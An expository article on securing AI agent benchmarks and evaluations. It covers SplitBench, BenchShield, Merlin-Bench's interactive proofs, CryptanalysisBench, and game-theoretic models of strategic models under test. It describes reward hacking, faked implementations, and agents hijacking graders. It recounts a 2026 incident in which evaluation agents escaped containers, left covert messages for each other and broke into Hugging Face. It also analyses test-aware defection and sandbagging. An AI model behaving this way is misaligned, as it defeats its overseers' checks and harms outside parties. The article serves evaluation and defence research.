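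Fresh environments prevent a different attack. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the file as Python and then as C in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the right answer. SplitBench runs the two in separate environments.

The network rules close some less obvious routes. A trusted relay adds the login when it forwards the agent's requests to the company that runs the model, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere. The relay also blocks access to the company's file storage, where the agent could leave notes for the next run.

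### What the SplitBench results show

A secure grader is of little use if nobody can move existing benchmarks to it. Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, with one agent rewriting each task and another reviewing the result. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10. Most of the others need special privileges, set a speed target or call for a running service, and SplitBench can't grade such tasks from a set of files.

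A comparison tested whether the new grader treats honest work like the old one. Two other models attempted the tasks, and both graders marked the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 5 of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it counted crashed tests as passed. In 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which only the original grader used. In the last, the agent's program gave different results from run to run. So the added security does not seem to have raised the completeness error on these tasks.

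Houlamy and colleagues report two sets of attacks, which deserve different weight. In the first, the agents that converted the tasks prepared 429 attacks on them. The original graders accepted 230 of these attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. This is strong evidence against the original graders but much weaker evidence for SplitBench, because a converted task had to reject all its prepared attacks before it could enter the benchmark.

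The second set, which produced the 307 completed attacks mentioned earlier, is a better test. The attacker made one fresh attempt on each converted task with a description of SplitBench's design, and another with the grading code as well. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of these 360 attempts. The others ended like this:

| Outcome | Design only | Design and grading code |
|---|---|---|
| SplitBench rejected the work | 117 | 126 |
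| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |

SplitBench blocked 75% of the completed attacks by an agent that could read the grading code, and 84% of those by an agent that couldn't. Most of the successful attacks exploited weak acceptance conditions, which carry over from the original task even when the grader is secure. This is one of the main objections to the approach.

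The three faked implementations are a bigger problem for SplitBench's central idea. In one task, the agent had to make a software library reject any input that contains a line break. The attacker's code left the library unchanged and replaced part of the adapter with a function that looked for line breaks and reported a rejection. The Oracle passed the work because the replies were right, and it checks only the replies, not how the code produced them. Keeping the expected answers secret protects "ace" in the earlier example, but it can't protect an answer that anyone can work out from the task description.

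The rule that the grader never accepts reported results also has an exception. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that old features still work. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the reported results of these tests because rewriting them all would take a lot of work. An agent could therefore break an old feature and hide the failure, but it still couldn't fake the new feature this way.

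The mistakes in converting the tasks show how easily a sound design can fail in practice. In a chess task, a comment in the grading code revealed the best move. The reviewing agent missed the comment, and the attacker read it. The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, converted the tasks, reviewed the conversions and attacked them, so a weakness it tends to overlook could have survived all three stages.

A smaller trial on the original graders gives some idea of how much SplitBench adds. Safeguards stopped most of the attempts, but of the 96 that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. The comparison favors SplitBench because the attackers were targeting the original graders, but the difference is still large. It came from planted files, altered test settings and code that took over the test program, as the design predicts.

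### BenchShield: checking what happened in a run

An evaluator may be unable to rebuild a benchmark, or may need to judge scores that already exist. Zheng and colleagues designed BenchShield for the narrower job of finding out whether a score came about within the rules. It models every evaluation as a fixed life cycle of setup, the agent's work, handover, grading, collection of the score and release of the results. Six conditions concern the structure of this process:

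1. The agent doesn't see protected information.
2. The agent doesn't control anything that belongs to the grader.
3. The agent's work reaches the grader only through the declared deliverables.
4. The score comes from the trusted grader.
5. Crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs count as failures.
6. Logs, feedback and leftover files don't leak protected information or affect later runs.

A seventh condition is that passing work should be what the benchmark's authors wanted. Software can check the first six conditions from records of what happened, but the seventh requires interpretation. BenchShield uses AI auditors for this, each of which sees only the evidence for its own question. An auditor can flag a run but can't change the record.

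Before a run, BenchShield traces the paths by which the agent could influence the score or get hidden data. During the run, it records which of these paths the agent takes. It then gives one of four verdicts. *Checked* means the run satisfied the conditions. *VectorExposed* means the task offers a way to cheat but there's no evidence that the agent used it. *AgentViolation* means the agent used or tried to use a forbidden path. *Inconclusive* means the evidence is missing or contradictory.

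Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield's verdicts on 144 runs, of which 84 were honest and 60 contained a known exploit. It returned *Inconclusive* for 18. Its verdicts were correct for 121 of the other 126 (96%), and it passed none of the exploits as *Checked*. It wrongly reported violations in three honest runs, all among the 40 honest runs on vulnerable tasks that received a definite verdict. That is a false alarm rate of 7.5%, though from a small sample. If 2% of the runs on such tasks were dishonest, only about one in five reported violations would be real. A reported violation would then be a good reason to review the run before deciding whether to disqualify it.

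An easier approach is to have an AI model read the transcript of the agent's actions and decide whether it cheated. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on 40 runs, the model was right 36% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. A transcript shows what the agent attempted, but often not whether the attempt reached the grader. The agent's written reasoning helps only sometimes. In Thaman's tests, 28% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning included no explicit justification for the shortcut.

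Zheng and colleagues also used BenchShield's data to compare defences, working out which exploits each common form of isolation would have prevented in 178 task packages with known exploits. Running the grader in a separate environment was by far the most effective. For each of the first four conditions, it would have closed the routes in 82–95% of the packages that violated the condition. Blocking the network would have closed the routes in only 2% of the vulnerable packages, since most exploits in this collection were local. No form of isolation helped with the fifth or seventh condition, because both depend on how the grader interprets what it receives. SplitBench handles the fifth by counting every crash as a failure and leaves the seventh to task authors.

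Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 runs they labelled, or 69%, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat. They drew the 456 from a pool of more than 31,000 public runs, keeping those with complete records. Of these, 383 came from checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, and the collection includes exploits that agents produced on request. The other 73 came from two benchmarks with 31,482 public runs between them, and 62 contained reward hacking. The rate on those two benchmarks is therefore at least about 0.2%, but it could be much higher because nobody labelled the other runs.

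In the collection, the median first attempt at cheating came 60% of the way through the run, after the agent had done some legitimate work. Neither a check of the starting conditions nor a look at the final answer would have caught the attempt itself.

### When the isolation fails

SplitBench and BenchShield both assume that the agent stays where the evaluator puts it. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which that assumption was doubtful. The agent had a restricted account that could not write to the folder for answers. It discovered that the service that manages the containers accepted commands from inside the agent's container without a password, and used the service to put its answer in the folder. The grader rejected the answer, so the score was right. But no file in the task mentioned the service, so the task's authors could not have found the problem by checking their own work.

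A far more serious failure occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing unreleased and recent models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software flaws to obtain a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran these tests without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own container with no direct internet connection, but the containers could install software through Artifactory, a package server on OpenAI's research network that was connected to the internet.

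During training runs in May, agents started leaving notes for each other on the server. In late June, agents obtained administrator rights to it, and in early July their activity crashed it. OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names, and used a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. On July 9, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their containers. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find solutions to their tasks there.

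OpenAI connected these events only after a security alert on July 19. An alert on June 27 had led its staff to the message board, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

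The incident supports the claim that evaluators should plan for an adversary. Nobody had asked the agents to attack OpenAI or Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the search for solutions as a primary driver of the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. This fits Thaman's finding that agents cheat more on harder tasks, and it suggests that evaluators could take an easy precaution by removing tasks that may be impossible or giving the agent an acceptable way to stop.

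The incident weakens the isolation assumption. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that escapes its container as these did would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up with Docker, its container software. They rely on fixing flaws quickly and recommend stronger isolation underneath, such as a separate small virtual machine for each task. Quick fixes were not enough for OpenAI, whose agents took one day to find a replacement for the flaws it had just blocked. Virtual machines alone would not have been enough either, because the agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use.

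SplitBench would have closed some of the routes. Its agents hold no shared login, and its test environments have no network. However, many tasks require a package server while the agent is working, and a rule that limits which servers the agent may contact can't control what it does on the permitted ones. Houlamy and colleagues list this as an open problem. A filter that inspects each request would help, but it would have to read encrypted traffic and would itself become a target.

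According to OpenAI, most agents already had the right flag, which they had worked out from ExploitGym's published code. They had also read that the grader checks whether the agent used the intended flaw, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that condition. OpenAI's internal version of the grader made no such check, so the attacks did nothing for the agents' scores. An evaluator who considers only the false-pass game would miss most of what went wrong, because that game does not count damage to outsiders. She needs a separate limit on what the agent can reach, and it has to hold even when the grading is perfect.

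### Keeping the questions secret

Someone had already published ExploitGym's flags and the answers used in 12 of the SplitBench attacks. A container can't hide an answer that the model saw in training. The usual remedy is to keep part of a benchmark private and draw the real test from that part.

Private questions don't stay private for long if the evaluator has to send them to the company that made the model. The company could find them in its records and train the next model on them, even by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on her own computers, but few companies would hand over the weights of their best system.

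A double-blind evaluation is meant to keep the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the evaluator. One way is to run the model and the test inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them. Before sending anything, each side checks a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. The enclave then releases only the results that both sides agreed in advance to share.

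This addresses only one of the things the agent may access, hidden data that leaks through the developer. The model still has to read the questions, so an agent with a network connection or a shared folder could pass them on. The evaluator also has to trust the enclave's manufacturer. A grader inside an enclave can be as weak as any other, so the evaluator still needs to separate the answers from the agent's code.

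Secrecy also hinders the rest of this approach. Auditors found the 219 flaws by reading the benchmarks' code, and people check for cheating by reading the record of each run. Neither is possible if the enclave releases only a score. The two sides would have to let an auditor examine the benchmark before the test and agree on which records that auditor may see afterwards.

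## The case for tasks whose checks have proven error bounds

Most of the false passes that SplitBench let through came from weak tests, which isolation can't fix. Some researchers therefore choose tasks with a proven limit on the soundness error, which is the probability that a false claim passes the check. This limit follows from the task itself rather than from the software around it. Shu and colleagues built Merlin-Bench on this principle. They reject AI judges as graders because these offer "no theoretical guarantee of correctness".

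### Answers that come with a proof

In 36 of Merlin-Bench's 100 test cases, the agent submits a certificate, which is evidence that the grader can check directly. Suppose the agent claims that at most 7 litres a second can flow through a network of pipes from a source to a drain. It submits a plan that delivers 7 litres a second, which proves that this flow is possible. It also submits a set of pipes that have a total capacity of 7 litres a second and whose removal would cut the source off from the drain. All the water has to pass through these pipes, so no plan can deliver more. The grader only has to add and compare numbers, and a false claim never passes. The grader also doesn't hold an expected answer that the agent could steal.

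Many other claims have no known short certificate, so another 40 cases use interactive proofs, in which the grader sends random challenges that the agent must answer consistently. These cases come from six families of problems, and the bound of 2⁻²³ mentioned earlier applies to each of them.

### The sum-check protocol with small numbers

One of the six families uses the sum-check protocol, which lets a grader verify a huge sum without adding it up. For example, the function g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy has the values 1, 1, 3 and 6 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, so the sum is 11. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, which leaves 101 possible numbers to draw from.

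1. The agent claims that the sum is 11.
2. It adds up the two cases for y but leaves x open, and sends the result, 2 + 7x.
3. The grader checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11. It then draws a random x, say 5. The formula gives 37 there, so the agent must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
4. The agent sends g(5, y) = 11 + 15y.
5. The grader checks that 11 + 26 = 37 and draws a random y, say 4. The formula gives 71.
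6. The grader computes g(5, 4) itself. It gets 1 + 10 + 60 = 71 and accepts.

Now suppose the agent claims that the sum is 12. The true formula 2 + 7x would fail the check in step 3, so the agent has to send a different one, such as 2 + 8x. At x = 5 this gives 42 instead of the true value, 37, so the agent has to defend another false claim. It can send 11 + 20y, which passes the next check because 11 + 31 = 42. At y = 4 that formula gives 91, but the grader calculates 71 and rejects the claim.

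The agent can choose any false formula, but two different straight lines cross at most once. It therefore escapes in a given round only if the grader draws the crossing point, which has a probability of 1 in 101. Over two rounds, the chance of passing is below 2%.

More complicated functions produce curves instead of lines. Katz states the general rule, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, in *ZK Proofs*. For one variable, it implies that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/p, where p is the number of possible points. Merlin-Bench uses degrees of at most 5, at most 400 rounds and p = 2⁶¹ − 1. The soundness error is therefore at most 2,000/p, which is less than one in 10¹⁵.

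The sums in Merlin-Bench have at least 2²⁸⁸ terms, so neither side can add them one by one. An agent can still find the answer, but it has to discover the hidden structure in each case. In one case with 384 variables, every variable contributes a separate factor, so the whole sum equals the product of 384 sums of two terms each.

A grader that checked randomly chosen terms would almost never notice a single wrong one. The sum-check protocol catches an error of 1 as reliably as a large error, because the agent has to replace the true formula in both cases. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest agent either. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls this kind of guarantee "statistical soundness", as opposed to "computational soundness", which holds only against provers with limited computing time.

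### Why the challenges must be fresh

The proof assumes that the agent commits to each formula before it knows the next challenge. If it knew in advance that the grader would draw x = 5, it could claim 12 and send 25 + 63x. Its values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 88, and their sum leaves a remainder of 12. At x = 5 the formula gives 340, which leaves a remainder of 37, the true value. The agent could then answer the rest honestly and always pass.

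Merlin-Bench's grader therefore records each message before it draws the next number. The agent may see the number afterwards, so less has to stay secret than with a grader that keeps a file of expected answers. Merlin-Bench's grader only has to prevent the agent from predicting or influencing the draw.

Another family of tasks also requires secret challenges, as in the residue protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues. The agent has to show that no renaming of the points would make two networks of points and links identical. The grader secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the agent which one it was. Each challenge halves the soundness error, so 24 of them reduce it to 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Merlin-Bench allows only one session per case, so an agent can't improve its chances by starting over.

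All the pairs of networks in the benchmark differ, so the agent never argues for a false claim in this family. The bound of one in 17 million is therefore the chance that an agent guessing blindly passes a session. An agent that gets each challenge right 90% of the time would pass about 8% of its sessions.

Shu and colleagues propose a stricter version for the future. The grader would open one session for a claim and another for its opposite, and the agent would score only if it proved exactly one of them. The evaluator wouldn't need to know which claim was true and could include open problems.

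### How models did on Merlin-Bench

The remaining 24 cases use existing tools for checking proofs: Lean, the program verifier Dafny, and DRAT, a format for proving that a set of logical conditions has no solution. Shu and colleagues tested ten models as agents with tools and gave them ten minutes per case.

| Model | Certificates (36) | Interactive proofs (40) | Existing tools (24) | Total (100) |
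|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Stronger models have come out since. The ranking at the top also calls for some caution, because a case entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.6 Sol could complete it when given the reference solution. This filter removed tasks that Sol couldn't carry out, but it didn't check whether other models could carry out the tasks that remained.

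There is some evidence that puzzles about sums and networks measure something useful. Agents that did well on the first two groups of tasks also tended to do well with the existing tools, with a rank correlation of 0.83, although this comes from only 11 combinations of model and agent software.

### CryptanalysisBench: a task that is already a security game

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes. Cryptographers already define a break as a win in a security game, so the evaluators didn't have to invent acceptance conditions. The benchmark has 191 tasks, mostly based on candidates from four NIST competitions. Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes and unknown for almost all of the other 142, most of which also come in up to three weakened versions.

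The agent works in a container with the scheme's source code. It chooses a game, such as recovering the key or forging a message, and has two hours to write a script that wins it. A second container runs the challenger, which holds the keys and answers only the queries the game allows. The grader then runs the script against a challenger with fresh secrets.

A script that returns the right key has clearly won, but in the two-message game a blind guess is right half the time. The grader plays 20 games and requires at least 17 wins, which a guesser achieves with a probability of about 0.13%. That is about 10,000 times the largest error Merlin-Bench allows, and a tighter rule would need more games. The rule also rejects real attacks. A script that wins 75% of its games has broken the scheme by cryptographers' standards, but it would fail this test about 77% of the time.

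Fluri and colleagues tested five models, with two runs per task, and counted a scheme as broken if either run succeeded. The second column of results includes the weakened versions.

| Model | Known attacks (49 schemes) | No known practical attack, any version (142 schemes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
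| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 |

Some successes in the first column may come from memory, since the attacks are public. Memory is less likely to explain the best result in the second column. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages, skips a scrambling step when the message is empty. Two queries were enough to recover the full 128-bit key, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of this attack.

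A win in the game is still not always what the evaluator wanted to measure. Together, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength in the second group. Only two of these breaks, including the break of SpoC, exploited a flaw in the design. Two others used gaps in the written specification, and ten used programming mistakes in the reference code. All 14 count as wins under the rules, so an evaluator who wants to know whether models can defeat sound cryptographic designs has to sort them by hand.

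The results are already out of date, because in November 2026 the AI company MiniMax reported that an internal model had broken several more designs from the second group. These included Blender-256, where earlier models had only exploited mistakes in the code.

### Where the bounds stop

A proven bound requires a precise claim and a check that the grader has the resources to run. In principle, many problems meet both requirements. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory has an interactive proof. But the theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing time, which no real agent has. *How to Avoid Debate* studies more practical protocols, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier's time grows little faster than the length of the problem. Even these protocols don't help with open-ended work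 such as a research plan.

Some precise claims also take too much computation to test directly. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude had found on a version of the AES cipher with 7 rounds instead of 10. Nobody could confirm the attack by running it, because attacks of this kind need far more computation than anyone has. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, agrees with Anthropic that cryptographers should formalize their attack techniques, which would let a computer check the argument instead.

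The bounds apply to passes and provide little information about failures. Of the 16 interactive cases that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, 7 involved a protocol error, such as a malformed message. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 9 of the 40 interactive cases with the standard instructions, 14 with practical advice on running the protocol, and 22 with an expert's description of the hidden structure. On CryptanalysisBench, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks when it had 16 hours instead of two. The bounds also don't cover deliberate failure or how the model behaves in use.

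Finally, the theorem has to be right, and the grader has to do what the theorem describes. Mythos 5's other design-level break shows how the first condition can fail. The designers of KINDI, an encryption scheme, had published a proof that it resists attackers who can ask for decryptions. In one step, they claimed that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given key. This was false, and Mythos 5 used the error to recover the secret key.

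The second condition failed in an early version of CryptanalysisBench. A GPT model took over the program that ran the game and created a fake one that reported a win, and the grader accepted it. The same attack would work against the sum-check protocol, however small its error bound, if an agent could replace the grader. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that executes every check exactly. An AI model in that role may not. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that such a model may reject valid arguments or miss flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of its competence.

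A mathematical check can at least be small and easy to repeat. De Moura (2025), the creator of Lean, notes that users don't have to trust its built-in proof checker. They can export a proof and run it through separate checkers written in other programming languages, or write their own. An agent that had tampered with one checker would also have to defeat the others.

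## The case for treating the model as a strategic player

There is no bound like the sum-check protocol's for how a model behaves in use, so some economists and computer scientists try to prove something weaker. They assume the model acts as if it had certain aims and work out which behaviour would serve those aims under a given test. The test is useful if that behaviour is harmless or reveals the model's aims.

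This is the usual method of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

The case for treating a model as a strategic player doesn't depend on whether it has desires, because training and testing can select for models that act as if they were strategic. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes this kind of selection in an experiment with digital organisms. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that replicate quickly, so they checked replication rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. None of them planned this, because the checks removed the variants that replicated quickly during the tests.

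### The same clean record under different assumptions

The paper's main example is a coding assistant. A company gives it 1,000 test jobs and releases it only if none of the code contains a security flaw. Users then give it 10,000 real jobs. Before the tests, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to insert flaws once it is in use. Inserting a flaw counts as "defecting" and writing secure code as "complying".

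What a clean record means depends on what a misaligned assistant can do:

| A misaligned assistant... | Chance that it passes | Odds of misalignment after a pass | Flaws in 10,000 real jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects at a fixed rate of 1% | about 1 in 23,000 | below 1 to 20,000 | 100 |
| always knows whether it is in a test | 100% | 1 to 1 | 10,000 |
| never knows whether it is in a test | 37% | 1 to 2.7 | 10 |
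| sees a sure sign of real use in 1% of real jobs | 100% | 1 to 1 | 100 |
| can insert flaws that the company cannot detect | 100% | 1 to 1 | 10,000 |

The odds in the third row and all the numbers in the last two come from putting the example's figures into the paper's models.

The first row uses ordinary statistics and assumes that the assistant defects at the same rate in tests and in use. An assistant that recognises every test breaks this assumption. Its clean record shows that it can write secure code but gives no evidence about whether it will do so in use.

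For the third row, suppose that the tests look exactly like real jobs. The assistant then has to defect at the same rate p everywhere. It gets a payoff of 0 if the company doesn't release it. After release it gets 1 for each job on which it defects and u for each job on which it complies. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × [p + (1 − p)u],

where the first factor is the chance of passing every test. The paper's example sets u = 0, so the assistant doesn't care whether it complies in use or stays on the shelf. It therefore wants to make p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ as large as possible. A slightly higher p brings more flaws after release but also a greater risk of failing the tests. The two effects balance when 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate is p = 1/1001.

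At this rate the assistant passes with probability (1000/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and would then insert about ten flaws in 10,000 jobs. Multiplying the two gives 3.7 expected flaws from a misaligned assistant, a figure the paper doesn't state. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the chance of passing would still be about 37%, but the assistant would insert only about one flaw after release.

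The choice of u = 0 matters a great deal. If complying is worth 0.01 to the assistant, so that it would slightly rather work honestly than not at all, its best rate of inserting flaws is zero. If complying is worth −0.01, its best rate is about 1.1%, and its chance of passing is only about 1 in 57,000. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) uses the term "disciplining" for when tests make a misaligned model behave and "screening" for when they expose it.

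Nobody knows how to measure u for a real model, but the figure of 3.7 doesn't depend on it. An assistant that defects at the same rate p in tests and in use, for whatever reason, inserts 10,000 × p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ flaws on average, which is at most 3.7 for any p. The company therefore has to assume that the assistant can't tell tests from use, but it doesn't have to assume anything about the assistant's goals.

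### Imperfect recall

A human employee who had passed 1,000 tests would remember them and could plan to comply 1,000 times and then defect. The third row assumes that the assistant can't do this. In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it forgets its earlier moves or what it knew when it made them. Chen and colleagues propose that evaluators impose imperfect recall on the model, which is easier with software than with people. The evaluator starts every test and every real job from the same saved copy of the model and makes the tests and jobs look alike. The model may know that there will be 1,000 tests, but no copy can tell whether it is in the first test, the last one or a real job.

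A misaligned model gains nothing from its release if it complies everywhere, but it never gets released if it defects often. So it has to take some risk in the tests if it is to defect at all after release.

Chen and colleagues list three conditions a task must meet. The evaluator must be able to simulate it, the model's goals must depend on the result only in real use, and the evaluator must be able to judge the work. A proof of a conjecture is easy to judge, but a project that takes months is hard both to simulate and to judge. Copies of the model also mustn't leave each other messages, as OpenAI's agents did on their package server.

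A player with imperfect recall may be tempted to abandon a plan halfway, even though it was the best one at the start and nothing unexpected has happened since. Chen and colleagues assume that the model sticks to its best plan, but a real model might not, in which case their calculation would give the wrong defection rate.

### Clues and hidden harm

In the paper's next model, a few jobs contain a sure sign that they are tests or that they are real, while most reveal nothing. The effects of these signs differ greatly depending on where they appear.

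Suppose the assistant can recognize 90% of the tests as tests but can never tell that a real job is real. It complies in the tests it recognizes, so only the other 100 can reveal that it defects. It can therefore defect ten times as often in use as before and still have a 37% chance of passing. The company can compensate with more tests or better ones.

If some real jobs carry a sure sign that they are real, such as a live bank transfer that no tester could have faked, the assistant can wait for them. It inserts flaws only where it sees such a sign and complies in every test and every unclear job, so no number of tests will expose it. With the numbers in this example and u = 0, waiting is the best strategy when more than about one real job in 1,000 carries a sure sign.

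Clues may also be unreliable. Suppose the assistant correctly recognises 99% of tests and 90% of real jobs but can never be certain. With u = 0, it still passes 37% of the time, but it would then insert about 900 flaws instead of ten. Chen and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for models that would rather not be deployed than comply. If every clue such a model might see also appears in tests at some minimum rate, enough tests will almost certainly expose the model. Arguing that the model is safe therefore requires showing that no clue appears only in real use, which is difficult because the claim covers everything that could happen after release.

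The last model gives the assistant a third option, which is to insert flaws too subtle for the company to notice. A misaligned assistant then never has a reason to comply. If a subtle flaw is worth even 1% as much to it as an obvious one, its best strategy is to insert only subtle flaws, in the tests as well as in use. It passes the tests even if they are perfectly realistic. A company that relies on such tests has to show that its reviewers would recognise every kind of harm that matters, and adding tests doesn't make them better at recognising it.

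### Why a test needs a commitment

So far the company has always run its tests and acted on the results. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when testing costs money and nobody can force the evaluator to test.

In their example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If Bobble has instructed the AI to steal, Bobble ends up with $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without more information, Alice declines. Now Bobble shares some of the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer run it in a sandbox and find out exactly what it will do. The AI can't react to being in the sandbox.

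One might expect that Alice always checks and Bobble is always honest. But if Bobble is always honest, Alice can save $7,000 by skipping the check, and once she skips it, Bobble gains by stealing. In the equilibrium where they do business, both therefore act at random:

- Alice skips the check one time in six. Stealing then brings Bobble a sixth of $150,000 on average, which is the same $25,000 as honesty.
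- Bobble steals 7% of the time. Trusting blindly then costs Alice 7% of $100,000 on average, which is the same $7,000 as the check.

If the check cost only $1,000, Alice would still skip it one time in six, but Bobble would steal only 1% of the time. A cheaper check improves behaviour here, although the evaluator doesn't use it more often.

With the check, Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, while both make nothing if she walks away. Evaluation can therefore help the two sides cooperate, because it lets an honest party earn trust. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of games in which a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. But when one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the side that checks can benefit, and when cooperation depends on one side's privacy, the option to check can hurt both.

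The result is better still if Alice can commit to the check, for instance by paying the programmer in advance. Honesty is then always Bobble's best choice, and Alice makes $18,000. She could also make a binding promise to check at random slightly more than five times in six, which costs her less and still leaves Bobble no reason to steal. Without any check, Bobble would have to commit to honesty even though stealing would earn it $125,000 more. With the check, some commitment is still necessary, but Alice only has to commit to spending $7,000.

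The strategic player here is the company that built the AI. A model that can reason about its own evaluation faces the same question of whether anyone will check and act on what they find.

Commitment matters even more if the model remembers its tests. An evaluator who can't erase its memory could draw the number of tests at random and keep it secret, so that any task might be the first real one. Chen and colleagues show that this can work as well as imperfect recall, but only if the evaluator commits to the number drawn. If she can still change her mind, then after the largest possible number of tests the next task can only be real, and a misaligned model that remembers its tests will certainly defect on it. Such a model has complied until then, exactly like an aligned one, so the evaluator has learned nothing. If she was too suspicious to release the model untested, she won't release it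 now. The previous point then becomes the last at which she could release it, and the same reasoning rules out release there and at every earlier point. In equilibrium she does no better than if she had run no tests.

With imperfect recall, screening works without a commitment, because a clean record is evidence that the model is aligned. But the evaluator needs a commitment to get the full benefit of disciplining. Suppose a misaligned model would comply 90% of the time to be released, and the evaluator would accept that. She announces that she will reject any model that complies in fewer than 89% of the tests. If she can change her mind, she will release a model that misses this threshold as long as she expects it to comply often enough in use. The model can count on this, so it has no reason to comply 90% of the time.

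### When a low score pays

Safety frameworks such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which tie safeguards to test results, are commitments of a similar kind. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask how to design such a commitment when the model can choose its score. They assume that a model can hide an ability but can't fake one, which requires a grader that the model can't exploit. A strong model can therefore match a weaker model's score and get the same permissions. Sandbagging benefits the model only if a lower score brings looser limits.

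Suppose a model spends money on a user's behalf. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the harm grows with the square of the error, and a model with bias b has a spending target that is b above the right amount. If the model is able to exceed the spending cap, the best cap is 1 − b, which is 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.7 for a bias of 0.3.

Now suppose there are two equally likely models, and the more capable one has the larger bias. An evaluator who could see their true abilities would give the weaker model a cap of 0.9 and the stronger one a cap of 0.7. But the stronger model can score low and get 0.9. The evaluator's best option is to give both the same cap, about 0.78, which makes testing them pointless. If the stronger model has the smaller bias instead, it gets the looser cap and has no reason to hide its ability. The weaker model would like the looser cap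 but can't pass the harder test. The evaluator then does as well as if she knew everything about both.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a whole range of abilities. The results count against frameworks that tighten restrictions as dangerous abilities increase, because such rules reward sandbagging. A rule that a strategic model can't exploit would loosen limits only for abilities the model has shown, never because it failed to show one. The proofs assume that the evaluator knows how bias changes with ability, which nobody knows for current models. But even without that assumption, a model has an incentive to score low wherever a low score brings it more freedom.

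### How the guarantee differs from a cryptographic one

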